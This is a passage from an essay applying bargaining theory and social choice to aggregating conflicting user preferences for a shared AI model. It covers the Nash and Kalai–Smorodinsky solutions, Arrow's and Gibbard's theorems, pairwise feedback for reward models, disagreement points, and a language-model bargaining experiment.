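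The larger set in the table shows why the theorem holds. It contains a smaller set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10/13, 10/13). The smaller set is symmetric between the parties, so symmetry and efficiency require (10/13, 10/13) there. Both ideal utilities are also 1 in the larger set, so by monotonicity neither party may get less than 10/13. But (10/13, 10/13) lies on the edge of the larger set, where neither can gain without the other losing, so it must be the solution there too. Rescaling utilities turns any other two-party problem into one with d at (0, 0) and the ideal point at (1, 1), and the same argument then applies, provided that parties can always accept less utility.

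Under the Nash solution, party 2 loses 0.05 so that party 1 can gain 0.25, and someone who cares about the total might welcome that. The new options are also mostly ways to benefit party 1 at little loss to party 2. Monotonicity appeals mainly to people who think a party should never end up worse off because the group's options improve.

Rachmilevitch explains in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that no efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant rule can satisfy both contraction consistency and monotonicity. Among such rules, only the Nash solution satisfies the first and only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies the second. He studies compromises that guarantee each party at least the smaller of the two amounts it would get under these solutions. When there are two parties, each therefore gets at least half of its largest possible gain, because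 both solutions guarantee that much.

### Why no ranking fits

Suppose two parties can choose any pair of nonnegative utilities that add up to at most 1, and d is (0, 0). Each could get 1 at best, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is (1/2, 1/2). Now add a rule that party 2 may get no more than 1/2. The ideal point becomes (1, 1/2), so party 1 has to gain twice as much as party 2, and the solution moves to (2/3, 1/3).

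Both outcomes were available both times. No single ranking can explain both choices, because the first requires (1/2, 1/2) to rank above (2/3, 1/3) and the second requires the reverse. The Nash solution is (1/2, 1/2) in both cases, since its product of utilities, 1/4, is greater than the other outcome's 2/9.

A third menu rules out the possibility that the two outcomes are tied and the rule breaks the tie differently each time. Its corners are (0, 0), (0, 1/2), (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0), so the ideal point is (3/4, 1/2) and the solution is (0.5625, 0.375). The rule picks this outcome although (1/2, 1/2) is available, so a ranking would have to place it at least as high as (1/2, 1/2). On the first menu, the rule picked (1/2, 1/2) although (0.6, 0.4) was available, so (1/2, 1/2) must rank at least as high as (0.6, 0.4). But (0.6, 0.4) is better for both parties than (0.5625, 0.375), so no transitive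 ranking that respects unanimous preferences is consistent with these choices.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution avoids a social ordering, meaning one ranking that settles every choice the group might face. It violates contraction consistency, so by Peters and Wakker's theorem, even cyclic pairwise comparisons couldn't explain its choices.

Many bargaining theorists regard this as an advantage. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) argues that contraction consistency stops a solution from reflecting shifts in bargaining power when the menu shrinks. A party that can no longer threaten to hold out for 1 has less bargaining power. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (Thomson, 2022) reports that Nash himself expressed some misgivings about the condition in 1953.

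The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also keeps a limited form of contraction consistency. Removing outcomes doesn't change the choice as long as the old solution is still feasible and both d and the ideal point a, the most each party could get, stay the same. The line from d to a is then unchanged, and the old solution is still the last feasible point on it.

### The power to set the menu

This sensitivity lets whoever decides which options are available influence the outcome. Suppose the developer forbids any lottery that gives policy A a probability above 60%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery gave A 53%, so it is still allowed. But the cap lowers user 1's ideal utility from 9 to 7, and the solution now gives A a probability of 35%.

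User 1 can try the same thing in the other direction by proposing policy E, under which the model answers in full and in technical language that user 2 can't follow. E gives user 1 a utility of 12 and user 2 a utility of 0. Nobody expects to adopt it, but it raises user 1's ideal utility to 12, which raises A's probability to 73%.

| Menu | Ideal point | Probability of A, Kalai–Smorodinsky | Probability of A, Nash |
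|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and all lotteries | (9, 4) | 53% | 60% |
| No lottery with A above 60% | (7, 4) | 35% | 60% |
| Policy E added | (12, 4) | 73% | 60% |

Adding E reduces user 2's expected utility from 2.95 to 2.55. This doesn't violate monotonicity, because the condition rules out a loss for user 2 only if user 1's ideal stays the same. Kıbrıs describes the egalitarian solution, which satisfies the stronger condition that no one ever loses when the set grows. But because it gives everyone the same absolute gain over d, it depends on the units in which people measure their utilities.

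The ideal point excludes agreements that leave someone below d, which slightly limits the trick with E. A variant that Kalai and Robert Rosenthal discussed in 1978 includes such agreements, so user 1 could raise their ideal with proposals that user 2 would never accept.

A hostile menu-setter can always change the Nash outcome by removing it from the menu, but that interference is easy to see. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome can change even when the menu-setter only adds or removes options that would never have won. This is awkward for language models because their possible policies have no natural boundary. A developer can't put them all on the menu, and deciding how extreme a policy must be to be excluded already favors some users over others.

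### What fails with three or more parties

The formula extends easily to larger groups by giving every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, but the theorem that justified it holds only for two parties. Roth proved in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (1979) that with three or more parties, no rule combines strong efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity. This remains true even if monotonicity is weakened to cover only expansions that leave the whole ideal point unchanged. Nash's theorem, by contrast, holds for groups of any size.

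His example has two policies. Under P, user 1 gets 0 and users 2 and 3 get 1 each. Under Q, user 2 gets 0 and users 1 and 3 get 1 each. Everyone gets 0 without an agreement. Every efficient outcome is P, Q or a lottery between them, so user 3 always gets 1. He then enlarges the set to include all outcomes in which each user gets between 0 and 1 and the total is at most 2. The larger set is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency give each user 2/3. The ideal point is (1, 1, 1) in both sets, so by monotonicity user 3 shouldn't lose from the expansion, but they drop from 1 to 2/3.

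The Kalai–Smorodinsky formula satisfies symmetry, scale invariance and monotonicity here, but not efficiency. With only P and Q available, user 3's utility always equals the sum of the other two users' utilities, so all three can get equal fractions of their ideals only if they all get nothing. The formula therefore selects the disagreement point, although tossing a coin between P and Q would give the users expected utilities of (1/2, 1/2, 1).

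The problem is less severe if the parties can throw utility away. The formula then selects (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), and no other outcome is better for all three users. This satisfies the weak form of efficiency in Arrow's theorem, but user 3 still gives up half of what they could have had, and nobody else gains from it.

The problem doesn't arise for every group. In the earlier table, the three users whose preferences form a cycle have utilities of (3, 1, 2) for A, (2.5, 3, 1) for B and (1, 2, 3) for C, so each could get 3 at best. The formula gives A, B and C probabilities of about 28%, 33% and 39%. Everyone then gets 69% of their ideal, and no other lottery would help one user without hurting another. But a developer with thousands of users couldn't assume that the formula would always work this well.

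### Choices that depend on the path

In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow defended requiring a ranking by arguing that transitivity makes a group's choice independent of the path taken to reach it. The economist Charles Plott developed this idea in 1973. A group with too many options might split them into smaller sets, choose from each set, and then choose among the winners. The procedure is path independent if every way of splitting the options leads to the same final choice. The three users' majority voting is not path independent, since the order of the rounds decides which policy wins.

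The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails it too. In the earlier example, where the two parties' utilities may add up to at most 1, we can split the options into those that give party 2 at most 1/2 and those that give party 1 at most 3/4. Every option is in at least one of these sets. The solution picks (2/3, 1/3) from the first set and (3/7, 4/7) from the second. If the parties then bargain over lotteries between these two outcomes, they get (7/13, 6/13), or about (0.54, 0.46). Bargaining over all the options at once would give them (1/2, 1/2). The Nash solution gives (1/2, 1/2) whether they bargain in stages or all at once.

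However, path independence doesn't require a full ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Plott's analysis requires strict preference to be transitive, but not indifference. The group could be indifferent between B and A, and between A and C, and still prefer B to C. Sen proved in 1969 that this weaker requirement is compatible with all of Arrow's other conditions. It therefore seems to avoid Arrow's impossibility result while giving up very little of the ranking.

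### Gibbard's oligarchies

The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed how little the group gains from it. If a rule satisfies Arrow's other conditions and only ties may be intransitive, it is a "liberum veto oligarchy", in which some set of people, the oligarchs, get their way whenever they all agree, and the group never strictly prefers an option if even one of them strictly prefers the alternative. Gibbard wrote the proof for a Harvard seminar that Arrow, John Rawls and Sen ran in 1968–69 (Weymark 2014, *An Introduction to Allan Gibbard's Harvard Seminar Paper*) and published it decades later as *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (Gibbard 2014).

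The three users' rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, illustrate the main step. Suppose users 1 and 3 can decide any question they agree on, and so can users 1 and 2. The group then ranks A above B, because users 1 and 3 do, and B above C, because users 1 and 2 do. Strict preferences are transitive, so the group must also rank A above C, although only user 1 does. Pairwise independence then extends user 1's power to every other question, as in Arrow's proof.

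By the same reasoning, if two groups can each settle every question, the people who belong to both can settle every question by themselves. Repeating this step leaves a smallest such group, whose members are the oligarchs. None of them can be overruled, because any group that could overrule an oligarch could settle every question without that person.

If users 1 and 2 are the oligarchs, the group prefers B to C because they both do, and is indifferent between A and B and between A and C. User 3's opinion doesn't count unless an oligarch is indifferent. If all three are oligarchs, every pair of policies is tied and the developer learns nothing. If there is only one oligarch, that user is a dictator. In the companion paper *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, Gibbard (2014) calls the result a dilemma "as embarrassing as Arrow's".

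Gibbard's theorem allows some departure from a ranking, but it still assumes that one set of pairwise preferences lies behind every choice. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is not an oligarchy because it violates this assumption. If it followed such preferences, (1/2, 1/2) would remain a best choice after the menu shrank, since removing options can't add one that beats it.

### Is giving up the ranking enough?

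Gibbard traces Arrow's impossibility mainly to two requirements. Under independence, the group's choice shouldn't depend on preferences about unavailable options. Under fixity, the choice should follow a social preference that doesn't depend on which options are available. Gibbard argues that Arrow's case for independence undermines the case for fixity. If only the available options matter, the comparison between two of them might reasonably change when the others change.

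The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution drops fixity. It keeps independence in this form as long as the disagreement point counts as available, because the ideal point depends only on options on the menu. The disagreement point is available when either party can bring it about by walking away.

If the list of options is finite, dropping fixity can be enough by itself to avoid Arrow's theorem. A group could run a new Borda count on each menu, using only people's rankings of the options on it. This method respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, though its choices vary with the menu.

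That approach doesn't carry over to bargaining over a continuous range of outcomes, where there is no list of options to count. Kıbrıs reports that Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that, with two parties and infinitely many outcomes, a rule that uses only the order of each party's preferences either always gives one party everything it can get or always selects disagreement. This holds no matter how the rule depends on the menu.

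The case where utilities add up to at most 1 shows why. Replace party 1's utility u by u², and party 2's utility u by 2u − u². Neither change affects how either party ranks the outcomes. The set of feasible utility pairs stays the same, as do d and the ideal point, but the outcome that used to be (1/2, 1/2) is now (1/4, 3/4). A rule that uses only order has to pick the same outcome as before, and also the same pair of numbers, because the feasible set is the same. It therefore has to pick a pair that the change leaves fixed, and the only such pairs are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

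Applying the rule therefore requires knowing each party's fallback and best case, and also how far each compromise lies between them. Cardinal utilities measured from d to the ideal point provide this information.

This information would get around Arrow's theorem even if the menu never changed. On a fixed menu, a developer could rank the policies by the smallest fraction of the ideal gain that any user gets, which is the quantity that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution maximizes. This ranking is complete and transitive, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, but it lacks pairwise independence. For users 1 and 2, A scores 2/4 and B scores 4/9, so A ranks higher. Suppose the menu also contains a policy F that is worth 1 to user 1 and 3 to user 2. If user 2 comes to value F at 5, their ideal utility rises from 4 to 5. Although neither user has changed their mind about A or B, A's score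 drops to 2/5 and B moves ahead.

Unlike Nash's solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has no ranking that holds across menus. Both depend on information that Arrow excluded, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution needs more of it. The developer has to find out how much each user values their best available outcome as well as their fallback, and users have a reason to exaggerate. If user 1 claims that A is worth 12 to them instead of 9, A's probability rises from 53% to 57%. The same lie would help user 1 more under the Nash solution, where it raises A's probability from 60% to 75%.

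## Whether bargaining compares one person's welfare with another's

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions select the same outcome even if someone rescales their own utilities. A developer could therefore apply either one without knowing how one user's gain compares with another's. Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, states the standard view that neither solution needs interpersonal comparisons. If this view is right, the solutions do something that Arrow and Sen both once thought impossible.

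### The claim that comparisons are necessary

Arrow wrote in 1951 that without comparing people's utility, any method of combining preferences that works for a wide range of them either ignores what people want or follows a dictator. Sen's theorem seemed to confirm this by showing that measuring each person's utility more finely doesn't help on its own.

Comparisons between people did help. If levels of welfare can be compared, a rule can rank policies by how well off the worst-off person is (maximin). If gains can be compared, a rule can add them up (utilitarianism). Both rules meet Arrow's other conditions, with pairwise independence applied to utilities. The kind of comparison allowed largely determines the rule. Roberts reports that if only gains are comparable, the remaining rules are weighted sums of utilities. If only levels are comparable and everyone counts equally, a rule has to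 rank policies by the welfare of whoever is in one particular position, such as the worst-off. By the 1970s, several theorists were repeating the motto that social choice either compares people's welfare or is dictatorial.

### Two rules that seem to do without them

Later theorists rejected the motto because some rules drop pairwise independence instead. Baccelli examines two of them, the Borda count and relative utilitarianism.

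In his version of the Borda count, each person gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. A voter who moves one option can therefore change how the group ranks two others, as in the earlier example with four options.

The Borda count can also overrule a majority. If three people rank the options ABC and two rank them BCA, A beats each rival by three votes to two, but B wins the count by 7 points to 6. An and Du list this among the flaws that reward models inherit from the Borda count.

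Relative utilitarianism, as mentioned earlier, adds up utilities after rescaling each person's to run from 0 to 1. The score that person i gives option x is

(uᵢ(x) − min uᵢ) / (max uᵢ − min uᵢ).

In the earlier example, the three users' utilities were (3, 1, 2) for A, (2.5, 3, 1) for B and (1, 2, 3) for C. Their scores are:

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, answer in full | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
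| B, answer with warnings | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1.75 |
| C, decline | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

B comes first, as it did under the Nash product. But if user 1's utility for C rises from 1 to 2.25, user 1's range shrinks, and the gap between A and B goes from a quarter of that range to two-thirds. B's total drops to 1.33, below A's, although user 1 values A and B the same as before.

Neither rule needs a common scale of welfare. The economists Dhillon and Mertens published the first axioms for relative utilitarianism in 1999, and they wrote that their theorem disproved the older view that avoiding Arrow's result requires interpersonal comparisons. Most social choice theorists now hold that such comparisons are sufficient but not necessary, because giving up pairwise independence also avoids the result.

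### Baccelli's reply

Baccelli accepts that these rules refute the claim in the form that Arrow and Sen gave it. But he argues that the rules do compare people's welfare, and that dropping independence allows them to.

His argument starts from the fact that changing the zero and unit of someone's cardinal utilities doesn't affect the ratio between any two of their utility differences. Policy B takes user 1 three-quarters of the way from their worst policy to their best, and policy C takes user 2 half of the way. The first fraction stays larger however the two users' utilities are rescaled. This is a meaningful comparison between two people, and it doesn't assume that their utilities share a unit.

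The standard theory misses such comparisons because it defines utilities as comparable only if people must change their scales together, for example by switching to the same new unit. Baccelli proposes a broader test, under which utilities are comparable if some numerical comparison between people still holds after every permitted change of scale.

Pairwise independence excludes these ratios because they normally involve a third option. A rule that drops pairwise independence can use them. Arrow later accepted this, writing in 1967 that irrelevant alternatives "may permit empirically meaningful interpersonal comparisons".

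The Borda count is a harder case because ordinal utilities have no meaningful differences. But the number of options that someone ranks below A is the same whichever utilities represent their ranking, and the Borda count adds this number across people. Baccelli doesn't think the number measures welfare, so he calls this a comparison of other personal data.

Baccelli argues that a rule that uses a third option to rank two others still compares people's welfare. The argument covers rules that first convert each person's utilities to a standard scale, as both examples do, and then rank any two options by their standardized scores. If such a rule did not compare these scores between people, changing one person's scores for two options without changing their order could not affect the group's ranking of those options. That ranking would then depend only on how each person orders the two options,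 which is Arrow's original condition, and his theorem would apply. Rules based on market equilibria don't fit this pattern exactly, but Baccelli expects the argument to extend to them.

Baccelli concludes that any rule that respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator must compare either people's welfare or some other facts about them. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had already considered a similar claim and found it shallow, since even picking a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli answers that the no-dictator condition already excludes comparisons based only on people's names.

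Baccelli's reply is convincing about how the rules work, but it supports only part of the original claim. Arrow and Sen meant judgements about whose welfare is higher or whose gain is larger, and a Borda count doesn't require those. It does require someone to decide that one place in user 1's ranking should count as much as one place in user 2's, and Baccelli leaves open whether that is fair.

### Relative gains in the two bargaining solutions

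Baccelli notes that a similar analysis applies, within limits, to Nash bargaining. The Nash product compares one person's proportional gain with another's proportional loss. It ranked A above B for users 1 and 2 because moving from B to A multiplies user 1's gain by more than it divides user 2's.

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, two users' gains match when each is the same fraction of that user's ideal gain. The Nash solution gave user 1 78% of the ideal gain and user 2 70%, so user 2 is behind by this standard.

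Neither solution implies that the two users are equally well off. Suppose user 1 relies on the assistant to manage a serious illness and user 2 mostly uses it to settle arguments about vitamins. On a common scale of welfare, user 1's utilities might all be a hundred times larger, but multiplying them by a hundred changes neither solution. This may suit a developer who can't measure such differences, but anyone who thinks the assistant should serve sick people first will consider it a serious defect.

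Mariotti considers an arbitrator in roughly the developer's position, who believes there are facts about whose gain is larger but cannot discover them. For example, one party wants to play the trumpet and the other the drums, and the arbitrator can't tell who would enjoy playing more. The arbitrator can still try to avoid decisions that the missing facts would show to be unfair. Mariotti uses a weak test of fairness, the Suppes–Sen principle. An outcome fails the test if some other feasible outcome would be better for both parties, either directly or after their utilities are swapped.

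The Nash solution passes this test whatever the true scales are. It maximizes the product of the two parties' utilities, and swapping two utilities doesn't change their product, so an outcome that was better for both parties after a swap would already have had a higher product than the maximum, which is impossible. Mariotti proved that no other scale-invariant solution always passes.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails in his example, where the parties can choose among (0, 0), (0, 1), (5/8, 1), (9/8, 0) and all lotteries between them. It picks about (0.78, 0.69), although (0.725, 0.80) is also feasible. If the two utilities have the same unit, the second outcome gives more both to whoever is better off (0.80 instead of 0.78) and to whoever is worse off (0.725 instead of 0.69).

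The Nash solution can guarantee a little fairness between people without measuring their welfare on a common scale. The guarantee covers only gains over the disagreement point, so it doesn't correct for a disagreement point that is itself unfair.

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) develops the more general idea that people's utilities are comparable when they can all be read as amounts of a common unit. It shows that each of the most widely studied rules for aggregating preferences over lotteries amounts to adding up utilities in such a unit. On this view, anyone who objects to how a rule compares people should examine the unit it uses.

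### Ratio-scale utilities

The Nash product violates pairwise independence for utilities if d counts as one more option, but not if d is the fixed zero of everyone's utility scale. A fixed zero gives utilities a ratio scale, where only the unit can change, as with weight. User 1's utilities of 9 for A and 4 for B could become 18 and 8, but A would still be worth 2.25 times as much as B. For user 2, B is worth twice as much as A. With a fixed zero, these ratios depend only on the two options, so a rule can use them without information about a third.

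Weighted products of positive utilities, including the Nash product, rank two options using only the ratio of each person's utilities for them. They can therefore keep pairwise independence for utilities even when each person's utility is measured in its own unit. Baccelli takes this to show that measuring each person's welfare on a stronger scale is a third option, besides the usual two of comparing welfare between people and giving up independence.

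In the earlier example, the leaflet raised user 2's disagreement utility from 0 to 1, which moved B ahead of A.

| | d is one more option | d is everyone's fixed zero |
|---|---|---|
| User 2's utilities for A and B | 2 and 4, before and after | 2 and 4 before, 1 and 3 after |
| Has the input for A and B changed? | No | Yes |
| Does the reversal violate pairwise independence for utilities? | Yes | No |

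Both columns have the same users, policies and outcome. The fixed zero suits a developer whose users all have a stable fallback. It fits the leaflet less naturally, since the leaflet changes only what user 2 would do without the assistant.

Fixing the zero doesn't help the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in the same way, because its fractions still depend on each person's best option, which may be a third policy. The ideal point has to move with the menu, because that is how the solution responds to new opportunities. This rules out also fixing each person's ideal utility at 1, which would make every number comparable by definition because nobody could then rescale their utilities.

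### When a mediator sees only directions

The examples so far have assumed that somebody knows everyone's utilities. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) studied a mediator who proposes an outcome and learns only the direction in which each party would most like to change it, not how strongly they feel. They proved that no procedure using only this information can find the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in every standard bargaining problem.

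In their example, two parties choose a number x between 0 and 1. Party 1 wants 0 and bears a loss of x². Party 2 wants 1 and bears a loss of (x − 1)². Without an agreement, each bears a loss of 1. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both x = 1/2. If party 1's loss is x⁴ instead, so that small departures from 0 bother them less, the Nash solution moves to about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 0.62. But party 1 still always wants to move towards 0 and party 2 towards 1, so the mediator can't tell the two cases apart.

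In Gupta and colleagues' method, the mediator adds up the parties' preferred directions, weighting each by the distance between the current proposal and that party's favorite outcome. At x = 0.3, party 1 pulls the proposal down with a strength of 0.3 and party 2 pulls it up with a strength of 0.7. The proposal rises until it reaches 1/2, whichever cost party 1 has. If the mediator gave both directions the same strength, they would cancel in this example, and the proposal would stay wherever it started.

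If the parties' costs are smooth and curve upwards strongly enough, the Direction-based Bargaining Solution (DiBS) settles at a point where no small change would help everyone. It treats the parties symmetrically, and it satisfies contraction consistency if it can settle at only one point. Changing a party's utilities doesn't affect the result as long as that party's order of preference stays the same.

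In exchange for this robustness, DiBS compares distances between outcomes, which may have little to do with welfare. If the parties described the same outcomes by x² instead of x, they would settle at x ≈ 0.71 instead of x = 1/2. There is no natural way to measure distance between language model policies, so it isn't clear which measure a developer should use. The formula also doesn't include the disagreement point. If party 1 would lose only 0.1 by failing to agree, DiBS would still choose x = 1/2, where party 1 loses 0.25 and is worse off than with no agreement.

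The researchers tested DiBS in two simulations. In one, ten agents in two groups took up positions on a plane. Each agent wanted to be near the center and closer to its own group than to the other. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and DiBS solutions all produced balanced formations. The researchers then exaggerated one group's costs without changing the order of its preferences. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky formations shifted in that group's favor, while the DiBS formation stayed balanced.

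The other test had up to ten simulated investors divide a shared fund among 5 to 50 stocks. Here the mediator had to estimate each investor's preferred direction by asking which of two portfolios they preferred. As the number of questions per investor at each step grew from 1 to 10,000, the results came closer to those with exact directions. Portfolios with more stocks needed more questions. This supports the method of estimating directions, but it doesn't show that real investors would find the results fair.

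### What pairwise feedback reveals about utility

Language model annotators also answer questions about pairs, but developers can't ask each of them 10,000 questions per step. What developers can learn about cardinal utility from the answers depends on how often the same person answers and why their answers are inconsistent.

In the most favorable case, one person judges the same pairs many times and chooses exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that the developer can then recover that person's utilities, except for the zero point. If the person picks response y over response z with probability p, the gap in utility is ln(p/(1 − p)). Picking y 73% of the time implies a gap of 1, and 88% implies a gap of 2. The unit comes from the randomness in the person's choices, so an annotator who answers carelessly appears to have weak preferences.

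Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that consistency isn't the same as importance. Almost everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The choice rates are nearly identical, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the two improvements about the same value. Real datasets also usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which isn't enough to calculate a choice rate.

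Even for a single person, a training method that uses only choices between answers to the same question provably cannot always select the model that person likes best. Suppose one model gives the better answer to a medical question and another gives the better answer to a question about style. Two people who agree on the better answer to each question would give identical feedback, but they could want different models because they disagree about which question matters more.

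Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked annotators how much they would hypothetically pay for an improvement, and collected answers for more than 25,000 pairs of responses. In one test, annotators also said which they preferred overall of two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the stated amounts favored a model at least as good as the alternative in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone, so the amounts contain extra information.

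Combining different annotators' payments again requires comparing one person's welfare with another's. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of that annotator's values. This only changes the unit for a single annotator, but across annotators it gives the typical spread of each person's values equal weight, much as relative utilitarianism gives equal weight to the distance between each person's worst and best outcomes.

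Pooled choices reveal even less. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell imagine a college admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility each from seeing this information and the other 20% gain from it. The developer sees an 80–20 split however much the 20% gain. But including the information raises average utility by 3.2 if they gain 20 units each, and lowers it by 0.4 if they gain only 2.

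Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited pooled comparisons can't identify average utility in general.Such comparisons can identify which responses have higher average utility in special cases, such as when people's utilities vary around the average in the same random way for every response. Otherwise, the reward model's Borda ranking still weighs people's preferences against each other, but by rank instead of welfare. It gives little weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the low-income students but also limits the influence of fanatics.

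Knowing which answers came from the same person would help recover average utility. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a proof that average utility can't be recovered when each user makes only one comparison, and studies how many comparisons each user would have to make. Repeated judgments are expensive, especially on specialized tasks.

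Bargaining also requires knowing how much better each response is than having no agreement about the model. This feedback normally lacks that information because annotators compare one response with another. A developer could add "no assistant" to the options and ask about it repeatedly, but only after deciding that users would lose the assistant if they failed to agree.

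## What happens if people who share an AI system do not agree

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both require a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. When an employer and a union negotiate, that outcome is a strike, and each side can estimate what it would lose. People who share an AI model have no comparable outcome to go by, because they never meet to negotiate and the developer will probably release something however much they disagree. Someone therefore has to choose a disagreement point.

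### Five possible fallbacks

Suppose doctors and patients share one AI medical assistant, and count each group as a single party. A policy written for one group is worth 10 to that group and 0 to the other. A compromise policy, which answers in technical terms and adds a plain summary, is worth 7 to each. If outcomes are written as (doctors' utility, patients' utility), the efficient ones lie on two line segments, from (10, 0) to (7, 7) and from (7, 7) to (0, 10). The points inside each segment are lotteries between the policies at its ends.

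| If there is no agreement | Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets an assistant | (0, 0) | (7, 7) | (7, 7) |
| The existing model stays | (6, 2) | (7.57, 5.67) | (7.81, 5.12) |
| A coin toss picks one group's favorite | (5, 5) | (7, 7) | (7, 7) |
| A disaster that everyone dreads | (−100, −20) | (0, 10) | (3.89, 8.33) |
| Each group gets the best model it can afford | (8, 1) | (8.79, 2.83) | (8.79, 2.83) |

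Withholding the assistant when users disagree favors whoever can best do without it, such as user 2, who has the leaflet. The table covers the case where neither group has an alternative.

Keeping the existing model as the fallback favors the people it already serves, here the doctors. The Nash solution then uses the doctors' policy with a probability of about 19% and the compromise otherwise. A practical advantage of this fallback is that people can try the existing model and say what it is worth to them. It is also often what would happen if a developer abandoned an update.

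Choosing a person at random and adopting their favorite policy gives every view a chance in proportion to its support. Voting theorists call this random dictatorship, and it gives nobody a reason to lie about their favorite. It favors large groups but protects small ones that an existing model might ignore. If patients were 60% of users, the disagreement point would be (4, 6) and the Nash solution (6.67, 7.14). The method leaves room for bargaining only if some compromise is better than the lottery. Users 1 and 2 in the earlier sections had only policies A and B to choose from, so a coin toss between their favorites is already efficient and would leave them nothing to negotiate.

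Kaneko and Nakamura's theorem uses as its fallback a disaster that everyone ranks last. This kind of fallback favors whoever fears the disaster less. In the table, the gap between the disaster and the doctors' worst policy is ten times the gap between their worst and best policies. For patients, it is only twice as large. Doctors therefore prefer any policy so much more than the disaster that the choice among policies barely changes their side of the product, and the Nash solution gives patients everything they want. If both groups feared the disaster much more, the Nash product would rank policies almost exactly as a weighted sum of utilities does, with less weight for the more fearful group.

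If each group would otherwise get its own model, the better-funded group has an advantage in bargaining. Hospitals can pay for a good system, so doctors start from 8 and patients from 1. If both groups could get a model worth 8 to them, they would do better to split up, because no shared policy could give both groups that much.

Under the Nash solution, many different fallbacks lead to the same compromise. When the policy moves from (7, 7) towards the one doctors prefer, patients lose 7/3 of a unit for every unit that doctors gain. This raises the product only if the patients' gain over the fallback is more than 7/3 times the doctors'. The same holds with the roles reversed, so a fallback can be fairly lopsided without changing the result. A fallback of (6, 2) does change it, because patients then gain five times as much from the compromise as doctors do. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is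 more sensitive, and a fallback of (1, 0) is enough to shift it to (7.18, 6.57). A developer who is unsure about the fallback therefore has a reason to look for policies that nearly everyone likes, since the uncertainty matters less with them.

### When someone prefers no agreement

Suppose there is a third group, nurses, who expect the assistant to make their work worse. They value no release at 0, the compromise at −1, and the other two policies at −3. If the fallback is no release, every policy leaves the nurses worse off than no agreement, which violates Nash's assumption that at least one feasible outcome benefits everyone. All three groups would accept only no release, so doctors and patients would each give up the 7 they would gain from the compromise to spare the nurses a loss of 1.

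If failing to agree means having no model, bargaining gives a veto to anyone who would prefer that outcome, and a large population will almost certainly include such a person. Even if only 1% of users would rather the model didn't exist, a random panel of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them.

Doctors and patients might pay the nurses to accept the compromise, but a developer can't make such payments just by adjusting a model's behavior. Economists once proposed asking only whether the winners could compensate the losers, without requiring them to pay. Arrow objected in 1950 that this test can rank option x above option y and also y above x, so it is no more reliable than majority voting.

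Who holds a veto depends on the fallback. Suppose that without an agreement, an existing model worth −2 to the nurses stays in use. The compromise then leaves all three groups better off, by 1, 5 and 1, so the nurses would no longer veto it. But a doctor who prefers the existing model to every alternative could block any change.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each user the same fraction of their ideal gain, can leave everyone at the fallback even when nobody prefers that outcome, as in Roth's example with three users. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) gives another case, in which one party can gain only if nobody else does. If lotteries are unavailable, the fractions can then be equal only if nobody gains.

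A veto prevents losses but also has a drawback, and an experiment with language models shows both. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had Qwen3-Next-80B play three representatives, each told to maximize what its own group received. In every game, one representative named the plan it wanted, a second decided which plan to put to a vote, and all three voted. If any of them voted no, every group got its fallback.

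In one game, the fallback gave the three groups 41, 42 and 42. The second group's representative requested a plan that would have given them 51, 58 and 60. The first group's representative instead offered a plan that would have given them 77, 33 and 71. The second voted against it, so every group received the fallback. The requested plan had the highest Nash product of the four available, with gains of 10, 16 and 18 over the fallback.

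In all 60 games, the representative whose group stood to lose asked for a plan that would have helped everyone, but only 6 games ended with agreement on one. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Across both versions, the voters accepted all 37 offers that helped everyone, and that representative blocked all 83 that would have harmed its group.

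In an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, and each left some group worse off. Unanimity passed only two, and both helped everyone. The games had known payoffs and one model played all three roles, so they may not predict how people would negotiate. Even so, they suggest that although Nash's conditions guarantee an efficient result in theory, a real procedure with vetoes can miss deals that everyone would accept, because nobody puts them to a vote.

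### Threats, the status quo and people without a seat

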